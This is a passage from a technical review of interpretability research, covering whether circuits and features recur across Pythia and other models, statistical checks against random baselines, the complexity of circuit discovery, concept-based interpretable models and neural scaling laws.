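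- *Position:* the parts are in the same layer, or about equally deep in the network.
- *Development:* the parts form at about the same point in training.
- *Relations:* the parts connect to other parts in the same way.
- *Configuration:* the parts occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Two models can also share an algorithm, meaning the steps from input to output, but use different parts to carry it out. Researchers often compare the features that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder finds in each model, but those features depend on the tool as well as the model.

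### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the circuits for four simple tasks as Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights were trained. At each checkpoint they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

They studied one task in most detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In Pythia-160M, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads use this to turn attention away from John, and *name-mover heads* then copy the remaining name. *Copy suppression heads* also lower the probability of the repeated name.

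Individual heads did not keep these roles. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Among the heads that continue sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", the main one lost its role late in training, while a head six layers higher contributed more. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had persisted, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step. If disabling everything that feeds into the name movers lowers the model's score by 4 points, for example, and disabling only the heads that steer attention away from John lowers it by 3, those heads account for 75% of the drop. Across checkpoints and model sizes, these percentages were generally above 50%, and those for the name-mover and copy suppression heads were above 70%. None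 of them shifted dramatically when the heads changed.

This is good evidence that the algorithm is more stable than its parts, but only for one algorithm in one family of models. A score a little above 50% also leaves plenty of room for other routes. The details varied too. Pythia-160M didn't use one type of head that the larger models used, and larger models generally had larger circuits. Copy suppression heads improve performance on this task in Pythia but worsen it in GPT-2, where researchers first worked out the circuit. Tigges and colleagues warn that models' solutions may differ more on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

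### When heads form, and where

Trott's own experiment used heads that attend to the preceding token. Induction heads depend on these heads. The experiment covered nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and 16 checkpoints per run, mostly from the first 1,000 steps. Trott scored each head on a sentence by averaging the share of attention that each token after the first gave to the token just before it. In a four-token sentence, a head with shares of 90%, 70% and 80% scores 0.8.

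In models of all four sizes, strong attention to the preceding token appeared between about steps 500 and 2,000. The curves for different seeds of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for models of different sizes 0.95. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, because any two curves that start flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The narrow range of starting points is stronger evidence of similarity. In larger models, this attention started earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

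Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) similarly compared heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, and reports that the layers of the most important heads also varied. Trott's experiment measured only where heads attend, so it doesn't establish that heads with the same attention pattern do the same job.

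Tigges and colleagues also found that models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and that beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the task with John and Mary, for example, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned about as fast as the one with 160 million. This may not hold for harder abilities. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden new abilities to models learning particular attention patterns, which larger models learned faster and more reliably.

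All the Pythia models learned from the same text, the Pile, so each kind of pattern appeared about equally often in their training. Tigges and colleagues suggest that this may be why the models learned the tasks at similar times. If so, the timing depends on the Pile as much as on the transformer architecture, and a developer who changed the data would have to measure it again.

### Features that depend on the tool

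The features that sparse autoencoders find are less stable than heads, even when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They matched each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 that they are at right angles.)

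Only 30% of features were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for a dictionary of 32,000 features on Pythia-160M. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. These figures are for TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the most active features for each token. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent.

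Many features found by only one autoencoder still made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately when it would be active, but the other autoencoder had no matching feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

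*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) makes this look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the model and dictionary were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

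Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. The individual unstable features differed from run to run, but within each run they collectively covered much the same part of the activation space.

These experiments limit what comparisons between models can show. If two autoencoders trained on one model share 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two different models would not show that the models differ. Comparing stable features, or the regions that groups of features cover, would be safer.

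### Two algorithms for addition, or one

The evidence so far comes mostly from changing a model's seed or size. The rotation algorithm for modular addition can be used to test the effect of changing the architecture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They call the rotation algorithm the Clock because it adds two angles, and report that some networks use a different algorithm, the Pizza.

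A Pizza network also places each number on a circle, at the angle $wa$ for the number $a$. But it then takes the point halfway between the two inputs:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector on the right depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 2 and 4 and of 1 and 5 both lie on the line from the centre to 3. The network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, like a slice of pizza.

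The factor in front is a weakness, because it shrinks as the inputs move apart. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. A Pizza network should therefore give the right answer a lower score when the inputs are far apart, while a Clock network should not:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

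In a transformer with its attention fixed so that every position counts equally, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores produced by a single circle, while the Clock formula accounted for 75%. The network compensated for the weakness of a single circle by using several. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between fixed and normal. Networks with weak attention tended to use the Pizza, and those with strong attention tended to use the Clock. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as the networks got wider. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. The others used solutions that Zhong and colleagues did not fully work out.

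This looked like a counterexample to universality, because the networks seemed to have learned different algorithms from the same data. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped all neurons with the same frequency and studied each group as a whole. In the first layer, supposed Clock networks, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published, had the same disc-shaped arrangement as Pizza networks. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds were nearly indistinguishable.

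A different design choice mattered more. A network that received the two inputs side by side, instead of added together, arranged them on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The coordinates are

$$\text{torus: } (\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb) \qquad \text{disc: } (\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb)$$

so adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore regard both as versions of one universal structure. Their account assumes that each first-layer neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. It is less clear that it covers the many networks without circles.

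*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by an overlapping team, proposes an even more general description. A whole number below 15 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. For example, if the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. In the proposed algorithm, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the information from these sets.

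This abstract account predicts something specific. If the frequencies are random, the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than a share $\delta$ of the top score, with probability at least $\rho$, when the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For a margin of a quarter and a probability of 90%, 8 frequencies are enough modulo 59, and 14 are enough modulo 5,900. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

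So whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how narrowly we define "algorithm". But the disagreement is also factual, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say the Clock does not arise naturally in training. If they are right, interpretability researchers misdescribed one of the mechanisms they had studied most closely.

### Models that follow different rules

All the successful addition networks give the same answers, so a user has little reason to care how they compute them. The mechanism matters more when models agree on familiar inputs but disagree on new ones. For example, a network trained to recognize balanced strings of brackets could check that the brackets nest properly, or it could use a shortcut such as checking that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. If both rules give the same answers on the training data, the usual test scores won't show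 which one the network has learned.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) looked for signs of the rule in the attention patterns of small models, which numbered in the hundreds according to Biderman and colleagues. Models were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings if they had at least one head whose attention followed the nesting on data like the training data. This held both among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks. One-layer networks had no such heads and did not learn the rule. Attention patterns also predicted the behaviour of models held out of the analysis.

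The general finding here is a link between a kind of head and a kind of behaviour. The link can hold even if some models lack the head, and researchers could find it only because the models differed.

### Similar representations in different models

Some of the broadest claims about what models share are about representations rather than circuits or algorithms. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which items they place close together and which they place far apart. The paper suggests that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

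The evidence depends on how one measures agreement between models. One measure uses nearest neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, it compares the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly with the ten other captions that a language model represents as closest to that picture's caption. If three of those captions belong to those ten pictures, the overlap is 0.3. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

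Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on such measures by chance. CKA rises when models have more activations relative to the number of items, even if the activations are random. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances for a pair to match well by coincidence.

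To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the best score many times. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

With a maximum of 1 and $\tau = 0.30$, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

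*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reached a different conclusion. With a similar correction, it found growing agreement about both close neighbours and the large-scale pattern of connections between items. Agreement weakened at both scales when the measure required distances to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that this matters because the idealised theory behind the Platonic hypothesis implies that distances should agree, while neighbour overlap ignores them.

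The convergence in neighbours seems real, and it holds across larger differences in data and architecture than any of the circuit studies cover. But it reveals little about mechanisms, because two models can place a terrier closer to a poodle than to a bus through completely different computations. Trott suggests that if the hypothesis is right, larger models might also converge on similar mechanisms, but nobody can infer that from neighbours alone.

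### How much detail a designer needs

Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the "wrong level of description", because a different neuron may detect them in another training run. This detail matters little for design, since a developer choosing a training recipe doesn't need to know which attention head will copy a name. But someone who wants to edit or monitor a particular model does need to know, and will have to find the head again after each training run.

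Automated tools could do that search with little effort, but researchers would still need general findings. Trott argues that they would need a theory to say what makes two models alike. Designers would also need general findings to make choices before training, because even a perfect tool can analyse a model only once training has started.

More general descriptions are already of some use. A developer training another Pythia-like model could expect it to attend to the preceding token by about step 2,000, and treat a failure to do so as a sign that something had gone wrong. But the best evidence for such regularities comes from varying the seed and size, while designers mostly want to change the data, the objective or the architecture. Evidence on how these changes affect mechanisms is thin and comes largely from toy tasks, though it does link some design choices to mechanisms, such as the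 torus that forms when a network receives its inputs side by side.

A description can also be too general. "The network has learned to judge brackets" may be true of every model in a study without helping a designer predict which of them will fail on unfamiliar strings. It is more useful to describe models by whether they have a head that follows the nesting, because this applies across many models and still separates those that behave differently. Researchers had to train and compare many networks to establish that, and it only partly guides design. A designer who wants a network to learn the nesting rule now knows not to use a single layer, but would still have to train several deeper networks and inspect them to find one that had learned it.

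## Whether explanations of trained models can be found and checked

Inspecting a network is useful only if the resulting explanation is true. A well-known neuroscience study showed how a standard analysis can produce false findings. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. They found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If every test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, 50,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

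*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### Features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the features with a common automated method, in which a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The language model then uses the description to judge whether the right tokens are marked in a set of passages.

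The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, while the random versions scored somewhat lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave the network a new random vector for each occurrence of a word. The features from this control scored near chance, so the test does detect when there is no structure.

Random layers probably do well because they preserve differences between words. "Tuesday" enters the network as the same vector each time, and a random layer turns it into another vector that is just as consistent. An autoencoder can therefore find a "Tuesday" feature, and the description "the word Tuesday" will be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

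Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. The average score did not reflect this difference, so they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and about the same on a test of editing the model (0.73 against 0.72). The restriction was fairly loose, since a direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees and the rest of the autoencoder trained as usual. Even so, the similar results are a reason to doubt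 that a score of 0.90 proves training found the right directions.

They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which features an autoencoder found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, and another type found only 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, though some types find many more than others.

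### Testing against random baselines

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which can be wrong by chance and needs a margin of error. The simplest check is to run the same method on random networks. Suppose a probe gets the score $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the trained network. The researcher makes $B$ randomised copies, trains a probe on each, and calculates

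$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least } T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 4%. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual 5% threshold if none does as well as the trained network.

Probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT did far better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions significantly only in the middle layers. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The vectors that enter the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. By the final layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained network than on copies with random layers, so the network had learned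 something about geography beyond what those vectors contain.

A layer can fail the random-baseline test and still contain the information. A word's part of speech, for example, is often obvious from the word itself, and random layers preserve that information. The baseline separates what the network computes from what is already in its input. Passing the test doesn't confirm the researcher's explanation, because the network may have learned something relevant that the researcher has misdescribed.

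Méloux and colleagues therefore ask for more than a comparison with random networks. Researchers should state which questions an explanation $e$ has to answer, which explanations they are willing to consider, and how they measure errors. The best explanation is the one that minimises

$$L(e) = \text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{the network's answer},\ e\text{'s prediction}\big)$$

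where $D$ is the size of the error. An explanation of how Pythia-1B chooses between "is" and "are", for instance, should predict what happens when someone disables a particular attention head or swaps in its activations from another sentence. If even the best candidate makes large errors, the researcher is considering the wrong kind of explanation. That could happen if features were not directions after all.

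Some interpretability researchers would rather wait for better methods. Méloux and colleagues reply that many past fixes, including random baselines for probes, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time. They also warn pragmatists that a tool can score well on a useful task by chance. Statistical checks often take little compute, since scrambling the labels or randomly rotating the activations requires no retraining. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

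Comparisons with random networks do little to weaken the best circuit analyses. A random network can't add modulo 113, so nobody would find in it five frequencies whose removal ruins its addition. Claims that rest on a readable label or a probe's accuracy are much more vulnerable to such comparisons.

### Several explanations of one network

An explanation can beat every random baseline even when other explanations do equally well. Statisticians call a problem *identifiable* if the evidence can in principle single out one answer. Méloux and colleagues think most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, and they give a tiny example.

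A network receives an input that is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The network therefore just repeats its input, by two routes. A researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. The next two tests force one part to 1 while the input is 0, which makes the full network output 1:

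| Proposed circuit | Repeats the input? | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | No | 0 | 0 |
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits score perfectly on the first test. The two smallest, A and B, are tied, and because the two parts are interchangeable, no general preference for simple explanations can choose between them. The forcing tests resolve the question because only the circuit with both parts matches the network on all of them.

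Running more kinds of experiment can reduce, but never increase, the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish between the remaining explanations, and a backup route may operate only on certain inputs. Yao and colleagues' circuit for "are", for example, leaves out a backup route, a second attention head that carries part of the same signal.

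The same ambiguity affects algorithms. Suppose a part of a network receives two bits and outputs 1 only when both are 1. It could be multiplying them or taking the smaller, which give the same results on bits. A researcher who can feed it 0.5 and 0.5 can distinguish the two, because multiplying gives 0.25 and taking the smaller gives 0.5. If the part never receives such values in use, the choice between the two descriptions may not matter.

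Researchers often test a proposed algorithm with *interchange interventions*, which use activation patching to check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. These interventions are stricter than ablation and include the forcing tests in the table. But Méloux and colleagues point out that incompatible algorithms can both score highly. An algorithm can score highly even though the network doesn't implement it, if the researcher allows a flexible enough mapping between the algorithm and the activations.

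How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In the toy network, "either route is enough" is a good finding, and for some purposes a better one than a description of either circuit alone. Reporting only A to a developer who wanted to remove an ability would be dangerous, because the network would still use B.

### A chip and a plate

One way to judge a method is to try it on a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, some were essential for one video game, such as Donkey Kong, but not for others. Each of these transistors does a small job, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happens to need in that form, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would misdescribe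 what it does. The methods found plenty of structure in the chip but did not show how it processes information.

Interpretability researchers can read and change every weight in a model, while neuroscientists can't record or alter every cell in a brain, but this advantage is not enough on its own. Jonas and Kording could do any experiment they liked on the chip, and methods that mostly removed single parts or looked for correlations still failed to explain it.

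Access does allow a more demanding test. A researcher can propose an algorithm, predict the effect of changing several parts at once, and rebuild the mechanism by hand, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. The lesson of the chip applies fully to naming a neuron after the one ability that disappears when that neuron is disabled, but much less to this kind of reconstruction.

The term "reverse engineering" also hides a disagreement about what counts as success. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, distinguish reverse engineering a substance from reverse engineering a computer. Europeans spent centuries trying to copy Chinese porcelain, and an alchemist in Saxony succeeded in 1708. Later in the century Josiah Spode, in Britain, made bone china with ash from cattle bones. The result only had to have the right properties. Engineers in the Soviet bloc who copied IBM's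 System/360 computers, by contrast, needed machines that computed the same things. Similar parts or correlated signals would not have shown that the machines did so, because different hardware can run the same program.

Guest and colleagues, writing about cognitive scientists who compare brains with neural networks, think neither kind of reverse engineering suits something nobody engineered. The distinction is still useful for trained networks, which people engineered only in part. An autoencoder that reconstructs 71% of the variation in some activations but finds only 8% of the features has done fairly well by the standard for porcelain and failed by the standard for computers.

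### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a network has one correct explanation, finding it could take too long. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the basic problem of deciding whether a given network contains a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input.

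Testing every subset of 100 neurons would take about 40 trillion years at a billion subsets per second, because there are $2^{100}$ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the question is *NP-hard*, which means that no method can answer it for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a search for a circuit. The puzzle gives a list of who knows whom and asks whether some group of $k$ people all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues construct a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances and two more. They choose the weights so that such a group exists exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit of

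$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

neurons. For a group of three, that is 3 pairs, 3 people and 2 extra neurons, or 8 in all. Anyone with a fast way to find small circuits could therefore also solve the puzzle fast.

Accepting a nearly smallest circuit does not avoid the problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee to come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or within whatever percentage of its size the user chooses. The same results hold for circuits that must match the network on every possible input.

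These proofs concern the worst case. They show that a network can be hard to analyse if someone chooses its weights to encode a puzzle, but not that training produces such networks. Finding the best weights for even a very small network is also NP-hard in general, yet developers routinely train enormous ones, because they need only good weights and because real problems are not the worst case. The proofs cover plain layered networks rather than complete transformers, although transformers contain layers of this kind.

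Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, argue that worst-case analysis is justified because so little is known about circuit discovery problems. They also point out that existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These results fit their theory, but crude methods or several equally good circuits would also produce them.

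The 2025 paper also identifies more modest problems that researchers can solve quickly. One is finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, but may include others it doesn't need. If researchers remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the behaviour breaks, the neurons left just before that point form such a circuit. They can find the point by testing halfway through the order and then repeatedly halving the range, which takes 13 tests for 8,192 neurons.

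Practical tools involve similar compromises. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of network locations it considers, so doubling the locations roughly quadruples the search time. That growth is manageable, but no tool this fast can be guaranteed to find the smallest circuit for every network. Many uses don't require that guarantee, as Yao and colleagues' study of Pythia's checkpoints shows.

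The results undermine the common hope that researchers can work out anything they want to know about a network because they can see everything inside it. They also limit what anyone can conclude from a failed search, since a tool that finds no circuit for deception might have missed one.

### Weather, and studying networks from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raised a broader objection in May 2025. They regard large neural networks as complex systems, like the brain or the weather, in which overall behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. Meteorologists, for example, forecast storms without tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that people could understand any faithful account of a huge model's mechanisms. They recommend working from the top down, starting with behaviour and patterns of activity across many neurons and looking for smaller parts only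 where that helps. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop, researchers look for a pattern that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then use it to monitor or steer the model.

Weather forecasting is a poor example for their view, because forecasters rely on mechanisms. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. They can ignore molecules because physicists found quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that summarise what molecules do. Nobody knows the equivalent quantities for a language model, and finding them may take a lot of work on its small parts.

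The objection is strong against the hope of explaining a whole frontier model neuron by neuron, but weak against studies of single circuits, some of which have plainly succeeded. Top-down methods also have the earlier problems. A pattern that seems to represent honesty may only track certain words in the prompt, and researchers need random baselines to rule that out too.

### Training models with explanations built in

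Adolfi and colleagues suggest that restricting a network's architecture might make it easier to analyse. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models and so has an interest in the result, has tried this with a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that post hoc methods are unreliable because nobody trained the model to make their explanations valid. They build the explanation into training instead.

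First they needed labels. They developed a system that assigns text to more than 33,000 concepts and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens. Then they placed a *concept module* between the transformer and the layer that scores possible tokens. Each concept has a direction $k_i$ and a strength $c_i$, and the score for a token $y$ is a sum of the form

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i c_i\,(k_i \cdot W_y) + \text{everything without a label}$$

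where $W_y$ is the list of output weights for that token. Suppose the concept "medicine" adds 2.0 to the score for "dose", "cooking" adds 0.5, and the unlabelled part adds 0.3. The total is 2.8, and switching off "medicine" lowers it to exactly 0.8. Nobody has to estimate the contributions afterwards.

Their model, Steerling-8B, also learns by filling in masked words. Because it was trained on text with missing words, removing one doesn't produce the unfamiliar activations that make ordinary ablation hard to trust.

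Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept module makes models less capable by training models of two types, with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. By the researchers' own measures, larger models were also easier to interpret, since they predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through them. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because computing power and data differed, that comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the concept module, so the experiments with and without it are better evidence of its effect.

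The module makes up 4% of the weights at this size, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models. Annotating a trillion tokens adds an expense that ordinary developers don't have.

However, the exact sum covers only the last step. It shows that "medicine" raised the score for "dose", but not how the transformer below detected that the text was about medicine. If the model solved an addition problem correctly, the module might show that a concept such as arithmetic contributed, but the method of adding would remain as obscure as in any other network. The sum also doesn't guarantee that a concept carries only what its label describes, and the unlabelled part could contain what safety researchers most want to find.

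Other researchers have changed training to simplify the mechanism itself, as Gao's team at OpenAI did to get smaller circuits. Both approaches require choosing interpretability before training, so they don't help with models that already exist, but they give designers a property they can aim for and measure.

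## Whether either kind of knowledge predicts or improves new models

We can judge every approach by what its supporters correctly predicted, or deliberately changed, before the training run that tested it. Fitted curves have the best record so far, though they contain no information about circuits and very little about how training works.

### Scaling laws

The best-known scaling law that relates a model's loss to its size and data comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to just over 16 billion weights, and fitted

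$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited model and limited data. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens they give

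$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model of this size, called Chinchilla, which had more than four times as many weights as the largest models used in the fit.

The fit contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from a coloured plot and fitted the formula again. The corrected fit gives a loss of about 1.97 for the same model, a difference of only 0.03. But in the original fit, the shortage of data adds twice as much to the loss as the shortage of weights, while in the corrected fit the two add about the same amount. The original fit therefore implies that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, and the corrected one about 20.

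Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 tokens per parameter because two other methods pointed to that ratio. They later confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding the published values had made the fit even worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the work and found that the practical advice holds up well. But a designer who trusted an accurate forecast of the loss could still have chosen the wrong training recipe.

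A close fit doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on several sets of runs. On one full set, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of that set, the error far outside the range was four times larger again. The rival formula's error there was about a sixth as large.

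A scaling law also assumes that the developer scales up a training recipe without otherwise changing it. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the later rate of decline by a factor of seven. This doesn't refute scaling laws, which don't describe how loss changes over calendar time. But better recipes change the constants in the formula, and the new constants can't be calculated from the old curve.

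### Where the exponents come from

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly a model improves with extra weights and data. Researchers measure them and, until recently, could not derive either one for any modern language model trained on natural text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived the exponent for data from two properties of the text.

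One property is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. Suppose that for tokens $n$ places apart it shrinks as $n^{-c}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about $D^{-1/2}$, so a model can learn to use a token $n$ places back only if the real correlation is stronger than that. Its useful reach is therefore roughly

$$n^* \approx D^{1/(2c)}$$

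The other property is how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the $n$ tokens before it, falls toward a floor as $n^{-\gamma}$. Putting the reach $n^*$ in place of $n$ gives

$$L - L_{\text{floor}} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2c)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-written children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $c = 0.88$. The predicted exponent is $0.325/1.76 \approx 0.185$, so doubling the data should remove about 12% of the loss above the floor. For Wikipedia articles the prediction is 0.141, or about 9% per doubling. They then trained small transformers on samples of different sizes from each dataset, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates.

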